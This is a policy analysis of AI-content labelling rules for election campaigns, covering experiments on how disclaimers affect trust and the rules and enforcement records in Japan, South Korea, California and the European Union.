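The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate. One version used real footage, and in the other AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. The foundation showed both with and without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". Approval fell sharply as soon as the words appeared, even on the version made without AI, according to Campaigns and Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study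 Finds*. Larger type reduced trust more, but many viewers missed the smaller type.

The article doesn't report how many people took part, and political consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers do harm. The word "manipulated" may also have caused some of the drop. But the result agrees with New York University's and with that of an experiment by Dempsey, cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues. In that experiment, voters who saw an AI disclosure found candidates less authentic and trustworthy.

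A campaign that obeys the rule risks losing some of its supporters' trust. This gives it an incentive to leave the label off, because the rule carries no penalty and the campaign may never be caught. Bad publicity could change that incentive if rivals and journalists look for missing labels.

A campaign may be able to soften the effect by explaining why it used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study of AI-made news images in which people reacted better to an explanation about protecting privacy than to one about saving money or to a simple disclaimer. They still trusted the images less than photographs. A candidate who illustrates a childcare policy with an AI-made family could add that the campaign used AI to avoid putting real children in an advertisement, if that is the true reason.

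### What people conclude from a missing label

Labels on some posts can also change how people see posts without them. In research on fact-checking, people found posts without a warning more credible when other posts had one, perhaps because they assumed that someone had checked the posts without warnings. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. It persists even when people are told how the labelling works, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

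Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect with AI labels. People who saw labels on AI images became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. This matters in Japan because the country does not require labels on old footage passed off as new or on misleadingly edited speeches.

The overall harm was small. Based on the researchers' measure of how well people told true claims from false ones, someone choosing between a true claim and a false one would pick the true one an estimated 63% of the time without labels and about 61% with them. The difference was only just statistically significant. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, so the effect may be limited to pictures.

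People kept relying on labels even when the labels were often wrong. One group saw deliberate mistakes in two of the six posts of each kind, where AI images had no label or ordinary photographs had one. This group was worse at rejecting false claims that came with AI images than the group that saw correct labels.

#### When only half of AI videos have a label

An example shows how much a viewer should conclude from a missing label. Suppose people post 1,000 realistic videos during a campaign, and 200 of them are AI-made. Honest campaigns and supporters made 120 of those, and people trying to deceive voters made the other 80. The honest group labels 80% of its videos and the deceivers label 5% of theirs, so half of the AI videos have a label.

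| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI videos | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Deceptive AI videos | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Real footage | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Together | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Without any labels, a given video would have a 20% chance of being AI-made. With labels in use, the chance for an unlabelled video is 100 in 900, or about 11%. A missing label is therefore some evidence that the footage is real, but a viewer who treats every unlabelled video as real will be wrong one time in nine.

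Most voters care more about whether a video is meant to deceive them than about whether it was made with AI. In this example, 8% of all the videos are deceptive AI fakes. The share is 76 in 900, or 8.4%, among unlabelled videos, so a missing label offers no reassurance. Among labelled videos it is only 4%, because labels come mostly from honest people. A viewer who takes the label as a sign of deception would therefore be mistaken.

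If honest campaigns labelled all 120 of their videos, the share of unlabelled videos that are deceptive fakes would rise from 8.4% to 8.7%. If platforms instead found half of the 76 hidden fakes and put warnings on them, the share would fall to 4.4%. A missing label therefore becomes reassuring only when someone other than the deceiver labels deceptive videos.

The result depends on the assumption that deceivers rarely label their videos. If both groups labelled half of their videos, deceptive fakes would make up 4.4% of the unlabelled ones without any help from platforms. That much labelling seems unlikely when there is no penalty for leaving off the label.

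### Distrust of true material

In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labelling an AI image also made people less likely to believe a true claim posted with it. The researchers had made these posts by rewriting the captions of fake images, so some participants may have wondered why a true story needed an AI picture. Voters could wonder the same about a campaign advertisement that uses one.

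Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, whether a person or AI had written them. This happened because people took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written everything without human supervision. A campaign can reduce this misunderstanding by stating what AI did, for example by labelling only an AI-made flood scene in an otherwise real video.

The Debrief reported on an experiment with text in which disclosing the use of AI made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. This result is hard to reconcile with the image experiments, in which labels lowered belief in false claims, so it is weak evidence about images.

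False warnings on genuine recordings can do more damage. Clark and Lewandowsky also filmed a real version of the bribery confession, with an actor and no AI. Viewers gave the man an average guilt rating of 2.18 without a warning and 1.29 when wrongly told the video was a deepfake. The drop was smaller in the experiment with the influencer and could have been due to chance. A politician caught on camera may therefore benefit from calling the recording AI-made, though most people in both experiments still believed the confession.

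The general reminder that deepfakes exist also lowered the rating for the real confession, to 1.49, although it didn't make people any more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings. A Japanese election commission that puts up posters telling voters to beware of AI videos could therefore weaken trust in genuine ones. It would do better to warn about a particular video that someone has confirmed is fake.

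Voters may also see violations that aren't there. Among participants in Höltervennhoff's experiment who saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought some ordinary photographs had been wrongly labelled. The question itself may have suggested these answers. But campaigns can expect complaints about missing labels on real footage, similar to the false claim in February that the video of a Centrist crowd was AI-made.

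### How far the results apply to Japan's rule

Japan's label doesn't have to state whether the content is true, so its closest match is the plain "AI-Generated" label in the image experiments. That label had a small effect on belief and a negligible effect on sharing, and these results are the best available guide to how Japan's label will perform. The deepfake warnings were much stronger because they appeared alone before the video, and Spearing's also stated that the content was probably false. A few characters in the corner of a campaign video will almost certainly have less effect than those warnings did.

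Platforms can go further. The ministry's draft guideline recommends warnings on AI material that could harm an election, and Wittenberg's results suggest that these warnings should say both that AI was used and that the material could mislead people. That wording would be unfair to an honest candidate who used an AI-made flood scene.

Another difference is that the labels in these experiments seemed to come from the platform or the researchers, whereas in Japan they will usually come from the person who posted the video. Viewers might respect a candidate for admitting to using AI, or they might trust a platform's notice more. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing how the source of a warning changes people's reactions.

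Participants' nationality may matter less than the date of the experiment. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no reliable difference between their American and European participants, and the Tokyo team based its conclusion about modest labels on a test in five countries. Wittenberg and colleagues collected their answers in 2023, when many Americans had little experience of AI images. By April 2027, Japanese voters will have seen far more of them. They may pay less attention to a label they see every day, or hold the use of AI less against a candidate.

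## How label rules have worked in other countries' elections

Experiments measure how viewers react to a label. Other countries' experience can help in judging whether campaigns will add one and whether penalties make a difference. South Korea bans realistic AI material in the three months before a vote. American states mostly regulate political advertisements, and the European Union requires labels on deepfakes year-round, whether or not they concern an election.

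### South Korea's 90-day ban

In South Korea's 2022 presidential race, the People Power Party published videos in which an AI copy of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, gave joking answers to questions, and younger voters liked them. That June, some of the party's local candidates used an AI copy of Yoon, by then president, to make it look as if he had endorsed them. The National Election Commission could do little because the election law had no penalty for this, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026).

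When a South Korean parliamentary committee took up AI-made campaign material in November 2023, it first leaned towards allowing it broadly and requiring a label, as Japan later did. Members also discussed how AI could make campaigns cheaper. Then Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member who now leads the People Power Party, argued that fake videos are hard to define in law and easy to abuse, and the committee moved to a ban.

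A South Korean lawmaker described looking at California, which restricted deepfakes for 60 days before an election, and Texas, which did so for 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*. California's restriction was much narrower than the ban South Korea adopted, which has none of California's conditions. The California law covered only deceptive media about a candidate, distributed with "actual malice" and meant to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024).

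#### What the law prohibits

South Korea's ban is in Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act and has applied since January 2024. From 90 days before an election until polling day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-made sound, images or video for election campaigning if the material is hard to distinguish from reality. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) puts the penalty at up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, roughly $6,800 to $34,000. The ban applies even if the content is true, the person shown agreed to it, or the material is labelled.

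Before the 90 days begin, people may use realistic AI material if they clearly label it as AI-generated. Anyone who leaves off the label risks a fine of up to 10 million won. False content is an offence even with a label, and the penalty is heavier without one.

In Japan, a candidate for mayor who publishes a realistic AI video of a flooded shopping street complies with the rule by labelling it. In South Korea, the same labelled video would be legal in the winter before a June election, but publishing it in the spring would be a crime even with the label.

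#### Removals, warnings and prosecutions

South Korean officials found 388 illegal AI posts during the general election of April 2024 and 10,510 during the presidential election of June 2025, according to the Kyunghyang Shinmun. For the local elections of June 2026, the election commission had asked for the deletion of 8,832 posts by 20 May. By 27 May, a week before the vote, the figure had reached 10,319, according to Digital Today.

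Very few of these posts led to a criminal case. Of the 8,832 posts counted by 20 May, the commission treated some as intentional or malicious. It made two criminal complaints, asked for one investigation and issued 32 warnings. The police opened more cases of their own, and their final figures appeared on 4 December, after the six-month limit for prosecuting election offences had run out. Choi (2026), in *Police Investigate 8,192 People in First Sole Handling of Election Crimes*, gives the numbers for illegal campaigning with deepfakes:

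| | Presidential election, June 2025 | Local elections, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal AI posts | 10,510 | 10,319 a week before the vote |
| People the police investigated | 26 | 87 |
| People the police referred to prosecutors | 3 | 26 |

The number of people investigated more than tripled in a year. But the local elections involved thousands of contests and the presidential election only one. The police also investigated twice as many people for election offences of all kinds as in the previous local elections, so not all of the increase can be due to AI.

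It is unclear how many of the 26 later faced charges. Prosecutors indicted 1,947 people over the June elections, including 254 for spreading falsehoods, according to *1,947 Indicted for Election Offences in the 3 June Local Elections* (Yoon, 2026). These figures do not count deepfake cases separately.

Some of the cases would be offences in almost any country. In February 2026 Park Seong-jin, who was running for mayor of a district of Ulsan, posted a fake news report in which an AI-made presenter said *TIME* magazine had chosen him as the right person to lead the district. The commission complained to the police, and he withdrew two weeks later.

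Other cases are closer to ordinary political insult. In May 2025 the commission filed a complaint over 35 online forum posts, which included pictures of presidential candidates sitting in cells in prison uniforms. The complaint also covered ten YouTube videos in which AI-made newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. Korea JoongAng Daily instead calls the Park case the first complaint. One may have been the first under the ban and the other the first for falsehoods made with a deepfake.

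The commission has also fined people without going to the police. In December 2025, a local branch in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes this as the first enforcement of the rules. The fines were probably for missing labels, because the ban for the June 2026 elections did not begin until 5 March and breaches of it go to the criminal courts.

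#### Material that officials miss

South Korea puts far more effort into finding AI material than Japan plans to. The commission has had a team of 440 people working on false information and defamation since December 2025, and it uses a detection program called Aegis that two state-backed institutes developed. An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff increasingly rely on the program because they often cannot recognize AI material by eye. They also have trouble identifying what people share in closed group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Japan's labeling requirement also covers such chats, and Japanese officials would have the same difficulty.

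An AI-made image can also spread before anyone identifies it as AI-made. On 13 May 2026 someone posted an image of a man seen from behind in a market, carrying shopping bags and wearing a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket. He looked like Cho Kuk, the party's candidate in a parliamentary by-election. People had viewed the image thousands of times by the time it emerged that AI had made it. Cho's campaign denied making it.

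Platforms do not always delete posts when the commission asks. Across four elections between 2022 and 2025, it detected 251,379 illegal posts, most of them unrelated to AI. Of these, 11,105 were still online despite its requests, some after nearly four years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong*. That is only about 4%, but Facebook, Instagram and YouTube were among the worst for leaving posts up and for responding slowly. At a parliamentary audit in October 2026, lawmakers criticised weaknesses in how the commission had handled deepfakes in June, according to *Audit Committee Condemns Failings in the 3 June Elections* (Yoo, 2026).

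### Disclosure laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law requiring AI labels in campaigns, but more than half of the states have rules on AI in political messages. Most of these rules either require a notice on certain political advertisements or ban unlabeled deceptive fakes of candidates.

California's disclosure law began as Assembly Bill 2355 in 2024. The first versions applied to any person or organisation and allowed any registered voter to ask a court to block an unlabelled advertisement. By June, legislators had limited the labelling duty to political committees and given enforcement to the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that polices campaign finance. The agency can seek a court order or a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, but a breach is not a crime. The final law replaced the bill's label, a sentence with a blank to fill in, with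 a single fixed phrase.

Under the June version of the bill, an edited picture needs a notice if the edit would give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding" of the material. Cosmetic adjustments, colour edits, cropping and resizing do not count. Japan's exception for minor changes has a similar purpose but gives no examples.

#### Missing notices in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first big test of these laws. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, identified at least 164 advertisements that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. About 113 of them (69%) did not disclose the use of AI, according to *AI ads are popular in 2026 midterms*, an Associated Press report in Japan Today.

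A 43-second video from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, showed AI-made versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walking through a park and making themselves look bad. Small text named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor throughout, but nothing mentioned AI, although New York law requires political communications to disclose it. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

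Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, compared the advertisements with a list of state laws. Notices appeared on 29% of the AI advertisements in states with a law on AI disclosure and on 32% in states without one.

The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence against disclosure laws. Ridout pointed out that some of the advertisements were outside the laws' scope. Tennessee's law, for example, covers only fakes that impersonate candidates. Some advertisements may also have aired before their state had a law. The sample is also small. If the 164 advertisements were split evenly between the two groups of states, chance could shift the difference in disclosure rates by about 14 percentage points either way. The data would then be compatible with laws that raise disclosure by around ten points, but not with laws that make it nearly universal.

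The true share of AI-made advertisements without a notice is probably higher than 69%. Researchers can identify labelled advertisements from the notice, but they have to recognise the others themselves, and the most convincing ones are the easiest to miss.

#### Rulings on free speech

American courts have been much more hostile to bans than to disclosure requirements for political committees. The leading case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, arose from a parody advertisement posted in July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. In it, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her candidacy. California then passed a law against maliciously distributing deceptive AI material about candidates, starting 120 days before an election. The law allowed parody only if it carried a label at least as large as any other text in the video.

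Kohls sued, and on 2 October 2024 federal judge John Mendez suspended almost all of the law. He found that a label of the required size would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video and obscured the joke. He left in place only the requirement that audio-only material include a spoken notice. In August 2025 he struck the law down for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

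The same month, Mendez struck down a California law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material. He based the decision on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, so the ruling does not settle whether such a requirement would violate free speech.

Other challenges have made less progress. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's criminal ban on election deepfakes, for reasons unrelated to whether it is constitutional. She decided that Kohls, who had also sued there, had no standing because his parodies fell outside the ban, and that the other plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long.

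These rulings did not affect California's disclosure law for political committees. American courts have long accepted rules requiring political advertisers to disclose who paid for a message, because voters can still see the message. A labeling requirement like Japan's also leaves the message visible, but it applies to private individuals, and a campaign's lawyers in the United States would challenge that first. Japan's law also avoids the problem of oversized labels because it sets no label size.

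### The European Union's general rule

The EU's rule is in Article 50 of its AI Act and has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the images, video and sound their systems produce, for example with a watermark, so that software can detect that they are AI-made. People and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, at the latest when someone first sees or hears it.

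Japan Today's *Made by AI?*, an AFP report, explains that a late amendment to the act gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The amendment did not postpone the duty to disclose deepfakes.

The act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This includes cloned voices, which Japan's requirement does not cover. The duty to disclose applies regardless of motive, so a business that posts deepfakes of invented rallies for advertising money must disclose them whether or not it wanted a particular candidate to win.

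The duty does not apply to people who use AI in a purely personal capacity, so it covers a party's media team but probably not a supporter who makes a realistic video at home and posts it for fun. Japan's rule covers both. In the South Korean cases and in Japan's February 2026 election, much of the trouble came from accounts with no official connection to a campaign.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act relaxes the disclosure duty for satire and art but does not remove it, although news reports often describe them as exempt. The maker of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still disclose that it contains a deepfake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A satirist could put the disclosure in the opening titles or the caption instead of covering the picture, which would have resolved Mendez's objection to the label on Kohls's parody. Japan has no special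 rule for satire, so a lifelike spoof meant to defeat a candidate needs the same notice as any other campaign video, although its maker can keep the notice small.

National authorities enforce Article 50, and a breach can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The duty is four months old, so there is no election record yet to compare with South Korea's three elections.

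Karen Massin of Google warned that if online content carries too many overlapping AI labels and legal notices, people will find it harder to get the context they need. Google has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but voters may stop reading a label if a general rule puts it on furniture advertisements as well as fake confessions. They would see the label less often if it were required only on election material.

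### The four rules side by side

California stands in for the American states in this table, because their laws differ widely.

| | Japan (from March 2027) | South Korea | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must label | Anyone who distributes the material online | Anyone who uses the material for campaigning | Political committees | Anyone using AI other than for purely personal purposes; AI companies must also mark their output |
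| Material | Realistic AI images and video | Realistic AI images, video and sound | Advertisements with realistic AI images, video or sound | Realistic AI images, video and sound on any subject |
| Period | During campaigning; for pure attacks, from notification day through polling day | Label until 90 days before the vote, then a complete ban | All year | All year |
| Prescribed wording | None | A clear statement that it is AI-generated | One fixed phrase | None |
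| Penalty | None | Fine for a missing label; up to seven years in prison for breaking the ban | Up to $5,000 per violation | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover |
| Platforms' duty in elections | Reduce harm and report yearly | Remove illegal posts when the election commission asks | None in force; a court struck down the state's law | The largest must assess and reduce risks to elections under the Digital Services Act |

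Japan's rule applies to more people than California's or the EU's, but breaking it has weaker consequences than breaking any of the others. It also doesn't cover sound, which is unusual, since even Utah's narrower law covers AI-made voices.

### Whether penalties raise compliance

South Korea has by far the harshest penalties of the four, yet its count of illegal AI posts rose 27-fold between the elections of 2024 and 2025. AI tools became far better and cheaper over those 14 months, and officials got better at finding illegal posts, so the increase doesn't prove that penalties don't work. Nobody knows how many posts there would have been without the ban.

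Figures from the early weeks of the ban point weakly in the other direction. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the commission found 129 violations from 29 January to 16 February 2024, or about seven a day. If the total of 388 for that election counts the same kind of post, the rate then fell to about five a day, even as the election approached. People may have learned about the ban and stopped, or officials may have found the easiest cases first.

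Criminologists generally find that a high chance of being caught deters people more than a severe penalty does. Police investigated 87 people over the June 2026 elections, compared with more than 10,000 posts. These figures do not give the exact odds of being investigated, because one person can post many times, but an anonymous supporter could reasonably expect only to lose the post. Candidates have more to fear because their identities are public and a conviction can end their careers.

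American campaigns risk little more by leaving off a label. The complaint against Blakeman went to the Board of Elections less than three months before the vote, and a penalty of a few thousand dollars is trivial to a campaign for governor. The Wesleyan figures suggest that label laws alone do not produce high compliance, but they don't measure the effect of a large, prompt fine.

Enforcement counts are a poor guide to how well label rules have worked because they include only the violations that someone found. If two countries' elections had equal numbers of realistic AI videos, a country that fines people for missing labels and employs staff to look for them would probably record more violations than one that does neither.

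| | With fines | Without fines |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI videos | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled | 700 | 300 |
| Unlabelled | 300 | 700 |
| Share of unlabelled videos that officials find | 80% | 10% |
| Violations on record | 240 | 70 |

The country with fines has more than twice the compliance but also more than three times the recorded violations, so judging compliance by recorded violations would be a mistake. This mistake is likely because a country that creates a penalty usually also hires people to enforce it. Japan may well record very few missing labels in April 2027 simply because no office has the job of counting them.

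South Korea's ban is even harder to assess than a label rule, because people who obey it leave no labelled videos for researchers to count. In Japan, the practical way to measure compliance would be to examine everything published by a complete set of accounts, such as the official accounts of every candidate for governor. Researchers could also ask the campaigns which pictures involved AI. This would still miss anonymous accounts, where compliance is probably worst.

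### Whether penalties chill lawful speech

South Korea's ban stops people from saying things that would be harmless elsewhere. On 1 October 2025, Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, asked the Constitutional Court to strike it down. Its complaint lists examples of what the ban can catch: a reconstruction of a real event that nobody filmed, satire about a candidate's conduct, a vivid illustration of a policy, and even improved weather in the background. It also mentions people who campaign behind an AI-made face because they fear retaliation. The group argues that the older offence of publishing falsehoods already covers the dangerous cases.

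That is a strong argument against the ban, which still applied in June 2026. The best reply is Jang's point about definitions. Officials with a few days to act can decide whether a video is realistic and AI-made more easily than whether it is misleading, and under a complete ban they don't have to decide whether it is misleading. But the ban also criminalizes people who mislead nobody. Under Japan's rule, all of Open Net's examples would be lawful if labeled, as long as the content was not false or defamatory.

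There is suggestive evidence from South Korea of chilling, in which people hold back speech the law permits. In April 2025, when many people were turning their profile pictures into cartoons in the style of the film company Studio Ghibli, the commission mentioned the trend in a warning to voters that using AI-made images for campaigning could be punished, according to the Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo, a legal newspaper. The ban covers only material that is hard to distinguish from reality, which a Ghibli-style drawing is not. A cautious voter who read the warning could easily have decided against posting a lawful cartoon.

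The commission's examples of offences were also ordinary, such as a voter making a realistic AI picture of a favourite candidate and posting it with a message of support. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask them why they are interfering with fans' posts. Some politicians also object, saying that AI saves campaigns money and that policing every supporter is unrealistic. These complaints show that the rule annoys people, but most come from people who did post something, since those who didn't post have no reason to call the commission.

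The United States offers little more evidence on how label rules work. Kohls argued that California's law threatened his parodies, and the court agreed that it burdened them. But the judge suspended the law about two weeks after the governor signed it, so people had hardly any time to change their behaviour. Many professional campaigns leave off the notice that disclosure laws require, so they do not seem intimidated by those laws.

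Most of the South Korean evidence concerns a prison sentence for material that is illegal even with a label. It does not apply directly to a small fine for a missing label, which anyone can avoid by adding a few words. Such a fine would still worry people who cannot tell whether they need a label. Listing the edits that do not need one, as California's bill did, would remove some of that worry without weakening enforcement.

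Removal figures cannot settle this question either, because a fall in AI posts could mean that a penalty had stopped deceptive fakes, frightened people out of posting lawful cartoons, or both. Researchers would have to ask supporters whether they had made or considered making something with AI, what it was, and, if they did not post it, why.
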